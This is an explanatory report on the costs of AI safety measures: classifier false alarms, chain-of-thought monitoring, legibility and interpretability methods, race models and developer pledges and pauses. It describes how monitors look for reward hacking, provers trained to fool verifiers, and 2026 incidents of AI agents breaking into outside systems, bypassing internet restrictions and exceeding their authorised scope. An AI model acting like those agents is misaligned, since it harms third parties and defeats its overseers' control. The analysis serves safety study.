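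In August 2026, about two months after the launch, Anthropic released a new biology classifier. Its researchers had rewritten the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, describing harmless uses in more detail, and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology fell by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back to Opus 5.

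A more accurate classifier may not solve this, because a request for help with drug research can resemble a request for help with a poison. For example, scientists developed captopril, a treatment for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Security specialists face a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless security requests, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary coding requests. This is partly deliberate. When the researchers set the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security request that resembled an attack. That weighting spares most customers from false alarms but allows more of them for people who defend computer systems.

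Blocked requests can also cost users money. The Decoder noted in its coverage of Fable 5 that rerouted requests still count towards the bill. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic charges the fallback model's own price for its answer and credits the user for some of the repeated processing. The user also pays for the blocked request if the biology classifier stops it before the model has written anything, but not if the security classifier does. Anthropic says that charging for blocked requests discourages coordinated attacks on its filters. It also says that biology is among the categories with the fewest false alarms, but a researcher whose legitimate request is blocked this way still pays for it.

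Developers can reduce the burden on specialists by verifying who they are, since a student and a poisoner can ask the same question. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for internal research, with filters that permit more biology requests. Its Cyber Verification Program loosens the security filters for organisations with a legitimate defensive purpose.

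Vetting has drawbacks too. Organisations have to apply and wait for approval, and a student or independent researcher may not qualify. When Anthropic published the rules for its Cyber Verification Program, Opus 5.5 was not available in it, so even an approved security team had to use Opus 5 if it wanted fewer restrictions.

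## What does it cost to keep a model's thinking readable?

Besides filtering a model's inputs and outputs, a developer can monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought, where the model may write that it intends to cheat on a task before it does so. This works only if the text contains the relevant reasoning in a form the monitor can follow. Keeping it that way can require more inference compute or reduce capability, and the evidence so far suggests this alignment tax is moderate. Making a model's internal calculations readable takes far more compute. In OpenAI's experiments, models with readable calculations needed 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models with similar ability.

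### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls what developers give up for easier monitoring a "monitorability tax". The company built 13 evaluations to measure monitorability. In some, the researchers change a model's input and test whether a monitor, usually another language model, can find the reason for the changed behaviour in the chain of thought. Others use problems for which experts have listed the few valid solutions, and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict something the researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

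The score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, is a simple product:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and random guessing averages at most 0.25.

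OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. It also found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability. Model size was more of a concern, because a larger model does more calculation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen in its activations instead of its text.

To study this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers ran every model at many levels of reasoning effort and recorded its average score on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and CodeForces, a test of competitive programming. They interpolated between these results to compare the monitorability of models with equal capability.

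In general, a developer could run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. The smaller model can reach comparable capability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for this extra compute and also for a small loss of capability. An example with invented numbers shows how the extra compute and the lost capability are related.

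| Option | Compute per 1,000 tokens | Tokens written | Total compute | Problems solved (%) | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Large model, more effort | 10 | 2,000 | 20 | 64 | 0.45 |
| Small model, high effort | 1 | 20,000 | 20 | 60 | 0.65 |

The small model needs twice as much compute as the large model at low effort to solve as many problems, a tax of 100%. But if a developer let the large model think for longer, using the same 20 units of compute as the small model, it would solve 4 percentage points more problems. Both figures measure the same disadvantage of choosing the small model, so adding them together would count it twice.

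The exchange is possible only where the small model can match the larger one by reasoning longer. If a task needs the largest model at full effort, smaller models may be unable to do it however long they reason. The tax is then a loss of capability that more inference compute can't recover.

### How firm is the result?

OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, so chance differences between runs may have affected the comparison. The "medium" model's monitorability was well off the trend, possibly for this reason. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so a small model that matches a large one on competition mathematics may still be worse at unfamiliar work. If so, the real tax would be higher.

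OpenAI did not count waiting time either. In the invented example, the small model writes 20 times as many tokens as the large one at low effort. If it writes each token four times as fast, the user still waits five times as long. That may not matter for an overnight job, but it could make the small model useless for live conversation.

The monitorability scores also had a flaw, which *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later corrected. For evaluations that change the input, OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Even if the change has no effect, the target behaviour will by chance be more frequent with it in about half of the problems. The original study kept all of these problems, so the monitor lost points for not finding reasoning that had never occurred.

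The corrected method uses a random 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count (more than 1.96 standard errors) and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this method, an apparent drop in monitorability late in one reinforcement learning run turned out to be noise. OpenAI's comparison of model sizes predates the correction. If the larger models responded less to the changed inputs, the old method could have made them look harder to monitor than they were.

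### The cost of running the monitor

According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI already monitors the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models and of agents working inside the company. The monitors look for misbehaviour such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI also plans to publish monitorability results in the system cards for its new reasoning models. Guan and colleagues give no figure for the cost of this monitoring, and *Exstill* gives none for OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's tool use.

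List prices allow a rough estimate of the cost of monitoring a chain of thought. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and the monitor has the same prices as the model it monitors, reading a chain of thought costs 20% as much as writing it. If the monitor also writes a tenth as many tokens as it reads, the total rises to 30%. With a monitor at a tenth of those prices, the total would be 3%.

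Longer reasoning makes monitoring more expensive. In the earlier example, a monitor priced like the small model would cost 0.3 units per 1,000 tokens. It would add 0.3 units to the large model's cost of 10 at low effort and 6 units to the small model's cost of 20, raising the tax at equal capability from 100% to about 152%.

OpenAI found that larger monitors, and those that reasoned for longer, generally made better predictions, so a developer who chooses a monitor that uses less compute will generally get worse ones. Extra compute improved predictions faster when the monitor could read the model's chain of thought than when it could see only the model's actions and answers.

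A developer could also save the checks that use more compute for doubtful cases. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their answers, such as whether they had relied on a hint, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought as well. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had originally reasoned little. If 1% of answers need a follow-up that doubles their compute, the average compute per answer rises by 1%. OpenAI tested only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

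### Can training make reasoning easier to monitor?

Some training makes chains of thought less informative, including training that compresses them to save tokens. A developer that avoids compression gives up that saving. If compression could halve the length of a model's reasoning without losing accuracy, keeping the longer version would cost twice as much as using the compressed one, even though the developer's bill would not rise.

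*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes restoring monitorability with a further stage of training that increases the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. Mutual information measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. If a model answers yes and no equally often, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. A chain of thought that lets the reader predict the answer with 90% accuracy removes about 0.53 bits.

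The researchers tested this training on three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, and it restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped models whose reasoning was intact. The training is a development tax, incurred once, while a smaller model that reasons for longer uses extra compute for every answer. The training will be the smaller tax if it leaves capability and the length of the reasoning roughly unchanged.

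Some evidence also suggests that monitorability doesn't always require more text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies OpenAI's released evaluations to DiffusionGemma, which refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token at a time. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though it reasoned less on every evaluation. This may be partly because it still wrote its blocks in sequence. The comparison also doesn't cover whether a monitor can predict a property of the output, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one released dataset that tests this.

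A chain of thought doesn't have to record everything a model calculates. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the working. Requiring a complete record would presumably raise the tax without helping the monitor much.

### The legibility tax

A solution is legible if a reader can check whether it is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only for correct answers can make its solutions illegible. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only the right final answer. It became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds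 to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. In each round, they first trained the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next verifier was trained on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool.

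By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the starting model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate than the starting model. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

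A second attempt might recover these 20 points, as in the earlier example of a model that solves 60% of problems. The trained verifier could choose between the two solutions, but it would sometimes pick the wrong one, so the tax would be somewhat more than 100% in inference compute.

The result also depends on the size of the verifier. Training worked similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to check.

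Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method overstated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to turn its working into a legible solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers. Both the solver and the translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model from Meta.

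The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the older method scored only 22.3%. They acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair, because the prover in the older method could not reason before writing its solution. The translator's success in keeping the solver's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because it only had to copy the final answer, which it did 99.8% of the time.

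Making the solution legible is the harder part, and Kim and Lee did not test legibility with people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured. Their system also needs more inference compute, because the translator has to read the solver's working and write a second solution. If the two texts are equally long, the compute roughly doubles, much as it would if the legible prover made a second attempt.

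Translation can't replace chain-of-thought monitoring. A legible solution lets a reader check the answer, but it may not show how the solver found it, so a monitor looking for misbehaviour would still need the solver's own reasoning.

### Inspecting the activations

Researchers also try to read a model's activations directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes the activations as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a very large set. It then reconstructs the original activations from this description. Any error in the reconstruction means the description left something out.

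*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, expresses this error as lost pretraining compute. The researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction of them from an autoencoder with 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Making up the loss would take ten times the compute.

A common alternative is to compare the reconstruction with deleting the activations, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good. Suppose that GPT-4's loss is 2.0, of which 0.5 is reducible, and that deletion raises it to 12. With the illustrative exponent of −0.05 used earlier for training compute, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.06. An autoencoder that raised GPT-4's loss to that level would avoid 99.4% of the damage from deletion, even though the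 effect would be equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute.

None of that 90% is an alignment tax if the autoencoder is only an inspection tool. Users receive answers from the original GPT-4, so the reconstruction error doesn't affect those answers. It does limit how much the developer can learn from the inspection.

The developer does pay to train and run the autoencoder. Assuming the activations at one point in the model are 10,000 numbers, a standard autoencoder would need 10,000 weights for each latent, or 160 billion for 16 million latents, just to calculate which latents are active. Checking every token would take about as much arithmetic as running a 160-billion-parameter model. A simple probe would need only 10,000 weights because it detects one thing. An autoencoder of this size is therefore better suited to investigating selected answers than to screening all traffic.

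### Models with readable circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the model itself readable. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each part of the network connects to few others, so researchers can trace the circuit that performs a simple task. One model's circuit for choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text had 12 components and 9 connections. Across 20 such tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

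Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability, a tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. Unlike an autoencoder, a weight-sparse model has to produce the answer itself, so its users would pay this tax on every answer. An answer that costs one cent from an ordinary model would cost between $1 and $10.

A model made mostly of zeros takes so much compute partly because removing weights makes a model of a given size less capable, so it has to be larger to compensate. Graphics chips are also designed to multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. When the zeros are scattered, a program has to either multiply by them anyway or use the slower circuits. Training also still calculates updates for every weight, because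 which weights are largest can change from step to step.

Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to make these models more efficient, but they don't think they can ever match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They conclude that this method can't feasibly produce a readable frontier model.

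Reading the circuits also takes staff time. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied in detail, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests a procedure that tries to explain each weight separately. Among nonzero weights with a large effect on the model's predictions, it could explain up to 20–30% in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary ones. A developer who trained a sparse model would therefore still have no explanation for most of its influential weights.

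A sparse model may be more practical as an inspection tool. Gao and colleagues trained one alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. They changed a signal in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then carried the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where it would have written a double one. The effect was weaker on a second task, which tested whether a line of code should end in a colon.

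With bridges, users would keep the ordinary model, and the developer would pay for the sparse one as part of its safety research. Training the sparse model to copy everything a frontier model does would still be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training it only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusal.

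## How large a tax will developers pay?

No developer is likely to sell a model that needs 100 times as much compute as its competitors' models, as a weight-sparse model would. It is less clear whether developers would accept 10% more compute or a delay of a few months. In theory, they should accept a larger tax when they have a comfortable lead or when their competitors have to accept one too. By early October 2026, they had made some large promises and accepted some much smaller delays, mostly after something had gone wrong.

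### Why even 10% might be too much

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Suppose several companies have equally capable pretrained models, and one gives up some translation performance to make its model better aligned. Customers who need translation can then switch to a company that didn't. Switching is especially easy for customers who use an API, so even a small disadvantage could lose the company many of them in the long run.

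Leike again gave the example of DALL·E 2, whose less restricted competitors, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, became more widely used. He cautioned that this is only a correlation. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was free to download, which could explain much of its popularity.

A 10% tax in Leike's sense means 10% more inference compute, which doesn't have to raise the price by 10%. If inference compute makes up half the price, the price rises by 5%, or the developer can accept a lower profit. The argument also assumes that competing models are equally good. A company with a clearly better model can lose some performance and still have the best one.

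Developers also seem willing to impose a much heavier tax on a few customers, as Anthropic did on biologists when it launched Fable 5.

A company without competitors would still have reasons to avoid the tax. Customers pay less for a worse model, alignment work costs money, and every day of delay loses revenue from people who would have bought the unaligned version.

Leike thought a much larger tax might be acceptable when a developer uses AI for alignment research, because the developer doesn't have to win customers for that AI. Suppose the AI's work on aligning each new generation of models would cost 1% as much as developing that generation. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. The alignment work would have to become 100 times as expensive to match the cost of developing the model. Delay would still matter, since capabilities could advance faster than the research. The tax could also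 compound if each generation of AI used for the research had a larger tax than the last.

### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled competition between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

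A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if the team doesn't care who succeeds, and 1 if it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of another team is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a chance of 1/*n* of winning, and the cut makes a disaster more likely in that case, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. No team has a reason to change its precautions when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

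*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Such a stable set of choices is called a Nash equilibrium.

The table gives the probability of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At this value, the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability (%) | Each team knows its own (%) | Everyone knows all (%) |
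|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

More enmity always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

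Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge also makes disaster more likely. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leading team chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. It is as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. In 2013, they thought researchers were effectively ignorant even of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers now publish benchmark scores with their releases, so the last column is probably closer to their position.

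In the model, complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. If better techniques reduced this alignment tax to *t* points, the score would be *c* − *ts*, which has the same effect on the race as replacing μ with μ/*t*. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, halving the tax would cut the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. Halving the enmity would have the same effect, so in the model technical research and better relations between developers can substitute for each other.

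These results depend on the assumption that a team that comes second earns nothing from its AI and can't cause a disaster. Today's developers compete in a market where second place is worth a great deal, so the pressure on them to cut corners should be weaker than in the model. That pressure would grow if they came to believe that the first company to build some future system would gain a decisive advantage.

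### Splitting compute between safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, included the price of compute. Their players are developers, usually two, who buy compute and divide it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). These produce

*p* = *BX*ₚ^β

*s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ)

where *p* is performance and *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The safety tax is θ. When θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on it. A negative θ means that better performance makes safety easier.

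A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, but every developer loses *d* if there is one. In one version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and in another only the winner can.

The main result for identical developers is that more expensive compute makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *k*, the odds of safety change by a factor of *k*^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9. With a heavy alignment tax of θ = 2, doubling all spending lowers the odds to about 6.4, an 86% chance of safety. With a light tax of θ = 0.5, doubling raises the odds to about 10.7, or 91%. A government that made compute more expensive for everyone could reduce safety if the alignment tax were light.

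Jensen and colleagues also asked what happens if a government or a cloud provider subsidises one developer's compute. A large enough subsidy brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the other developer can no longer compete and the subsidised one can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk. The result for large subsidies depends on the prize having a fixed size. If developers also wanted better AI for its own sake, the subsidised one would keep spending on performance.

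When the tax is heavy, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one, because helping the weaker one catch up leads both to cut precautions. If the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less cautious one is often safer, because it would cut its precautions more than the cautious one would if it fell behind.

These results come from computer calculations, not proofs. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. They also assumed that safety improves with compute in the same regular way as performance, though they acknowledged that there is much less evidence for this. The model's predictions about the direction of an effect are more reliable than its predictions about the size.

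### Two forecasts and a pledge

In December 2022, Paul Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture discussed how much developers would pay for alignment. Christiano expected it to receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1–5%. He also thought spending on alignment was hard to distinguish from spending on public relations, and he worried most that even well-funded research would achieve little.

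Christiano predicted a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle. He expected one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. He thought political and institutional obstacles would make a longer delay difficult.

They also disagreed about what evidence would persuade a company to wait. Christiano thought a company would be persuaded if tests suggested that an AI takeover had a real chance of succeeding and laboratory demonstrations showed a model behaving well until it could overpower its overseer. Alfour expected people to dismiss the demonstrations because the system already in use had done nothing dangerous.

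Seven months later, OpenAI made a promise that seemed to support Christiano. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on aligning AI much smarter than people, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Leike said on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the goal was to solve the problem by mid-2027.

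The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the compute OpenAI already had. Suppose the company had 100 units in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. The 20 units it promised would be 20% of its compute at first, but only 2.5% by July 2026.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team never received close to 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that it got far less in the quarterly budgets and that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for more. One said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year.

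In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the beginning.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later told US senators that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company, and that it was still upholding the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, although it called the new team its main research bet. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as written.

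The sources were anonymous, but Leike also said publicly that compute was short. The sources' account is good evidence that the pledge did not guarantee compute to the team created to use it. It can't settle the disagreement between Christiano and Alfour, because it concerns one team's compute, not the share of OpenAI's total investment that went to alignment.

### Delays in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it changed its policy and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts something close to this for a leader that knows how close its competitors are. The new policy made a large voluntary delay less likely, but it didn't by itself change any model's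 release date.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI then paused training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause applied to reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. At the end of July, Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

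In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

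All these pauses followed incidents in which AI agents had escaped the limits set for them. A company whose systems have just broken into someone else's has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thinks of alignment. So the pauses are weak evidence of how long a developer would wait over a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

The best example of a delay chosen for safety is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The company acted before customers had the model, but it did so soon after the other incidents. Few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the release might have made little commercial sense anyway.

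The two-week pause was about a sixth of the shortest delay Christiano had predicted, and it affected only part of OpenAI's training. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after its largest run resumed. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra could last much longer. So far, Christiano has been right that alarming evidence would make developers stop. Alfour's doubts about laboratory demonstrations also look reasonable, since most of the pauses came only after agents had reached systems outside the laboratory.

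That month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much longer delay than OpenAI's two-week pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown worth "an extra year or two". Amodei wanted the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed on its own only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators take up staff time and may find problems that delay a release, but accepting them is a much smaller commitment than waiting a year.

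### When every competitor pays

Amodei's wish for coordination makes economic sense, because a cost that all competitors bear doesn't give customers a reason to switch between them. Suppose two developers charge $10 for the same work, and a safety measure adds $1 in costs that they would pass on to customers. If only one adopts the measure, it charges 10% more than its competitor. If both have to adopt it, they both charge $11. Some customers may buy less at that price, but neither developer loses customers to the other.

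Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a similar result for safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1, no knowledge of capabilities and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 if there is no rule. This gives it a 40% chance of building a successful AI if it wins. Since each team has a one-in-five chance of winning, its overall chance of success is 8%. A rule requiring complete safety lowers every team's score by the same amount, so the most capable team still wins, and each team's chance of success rises to 20%.

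All five teams would prefer the rule to no rule, but each would gain by breaking it. A team that secretly reduced its precautions from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to 25% and its chance of success to 22.5%. Companies that want to take precautions together therefore need a way to check that the others are taking them.

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House in September 2026 does only a little to equalise the alignment tax between them. According to press reports, including the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Auditors could make cheating easier to detect. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and those measures don't require the companies to spend the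 same amount on safety or accept the same delay.

Illinois's audit law is binding, so a developer it covers can't withdraw when the cost becomes inconvenient. Any audit requirement imposes the burden of being audited on every developer it covers, but it evens out their spending on safety itself only if auditors hold them all to the same standard, instead of checking whether each company has followed its own policy. A state also has limited authority over developers that do no business there.

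The accord has only American signatories, so it leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also cannot stop people from downloading an open model and removing its refusals. Customers who dislike the cost or restrictions of a model covered by the accord can use a Chinese model or a modified open one instead.

An incomplete rule can still help. Suppose that four of the five teams in the earlier example must take complete precautions and the fifth is free to choose. If it reduces its precautions by *x*, its chance of winning is about 0.2 + *x*/2, and its chance of success is

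(1 − *x*)(0.2 + *x*/2)

This is highest at *x* = 0.3. The outsider then wins 35% of the time and causes a disaster in 30% of those cases, so the overall risk is about 10%, compared with 60% without a rule. Each of the other four teams has a 16% chance of success, less than the 20% it would have under a complete rule but twice what it would have without a rule.

The calculation assumes that the outsider is as capable as the others on average. A weaker outsider would attract fewer customers, so the companies covered by the rule could bear a larger tax before their customers left. The amount depends on how much better their models are than the outsider's.

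## How can a measured tax show whether a safety method is deployable?

Whether a developer can afford a safety method depends on the size of the tax and on what the model is for. An extra 25% in compute could ruin a cheap chat service but hardly matter for a model that does research inside the company. To get from a measured tax to a decision, a developer can follow these steps:

1. Decide how much safety the method has to add.
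2. Choose the baseline.
3. Measure the cost at several model sizes.
4. Convert the cost into compute, money or delay.
5. Combine it with the cost of the methods already in use.
6. Compare the total with what the setting allows.

Safety is the first thing to check because a developer can lower almost any method's alignment tax by weakening the method, as happened when Sun and colleagues mixed general-purpose data into Llama's safety training.

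The second step usually needs two baselines. A developer deciding whether to add a method should compare the model with and without it, keeping the existing safety measures in place both times. To find out whether a less careful competitor could undercut the product, the developer should compare it with a model that has no safety measures.

Measuring at several sizes matters because costs can grow or shrink with the model. Suppose a developer tests two methods on three models and extends the trend to a much larger one:

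| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Overhead of method A (%) | Overhead of method B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 (extrapolated) | 0.5 | 32 |

A developer who tested only the smallest model would choose method B, which is the wrong method for a large one. Method A meets Christiano's standard that the effort spent on alignment should grow more slowly than the project as a whole. Its absolute overhead still grows, roughly as compute to the power 0.7. Christiano first asked for a fixed amount of extra work, but conceded that this was too strict.

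The last row is the least reliable because it extrapolates to 100 times the scale of the largest test. A new kind of model can also break the trend. One critic told Christiano that methods for aligning two kinds of AI separately might not work on a system that combined them. Christiano expected that they usually would, but agreed that some combinations would create new problems. A developer who changes a model's design should therefore measure the tax again.

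### Adding a method to those already in use

Suppose a company sells a programming agent that uses 100 units of compute per task. A monitor that reads everything the agent writes adds 10%, and rerunning doubtful tasks adds 5%. The company is now considering a method that makes the agent's reasoning easier to follow but 25% longer.

| Safety measures | Compute per task |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Monitor | 110 |
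| Monitor and reruns | 115.5 |
| Monitor, reruns and longer reasoning | 144.4 |

The total overhead is 44%, because 1.05 × 1.10 × 1.25 ≈ 1.44. Adding the percentages would give only 40%. The new method uses 28.9 units instead of 25, since the monitor has more to read and each rerun takes longer.

Overheads multiply like this only if each measure uses compute in proportion to the total before it. If the monitor read only the agent's final code, which the new method doesn't lengthen, it would still use 10 units, and the total would be (125 + 10) × 1.05, or about 142. The developer also has to spread one-off compute, such as training, over the expected number of answers before combining it with the compute used for each answer, so a 5% increase in training compute and a 10% increase in inference compute don't combine into 15.5%.

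The company already uses 1.155 times the original compute. If customers would accept a total overhead of 30%, the new method would have to add less than about 13% to current compute, since 1.30/1.155 ≈ 1.126. The company could also drop an older method to make room.

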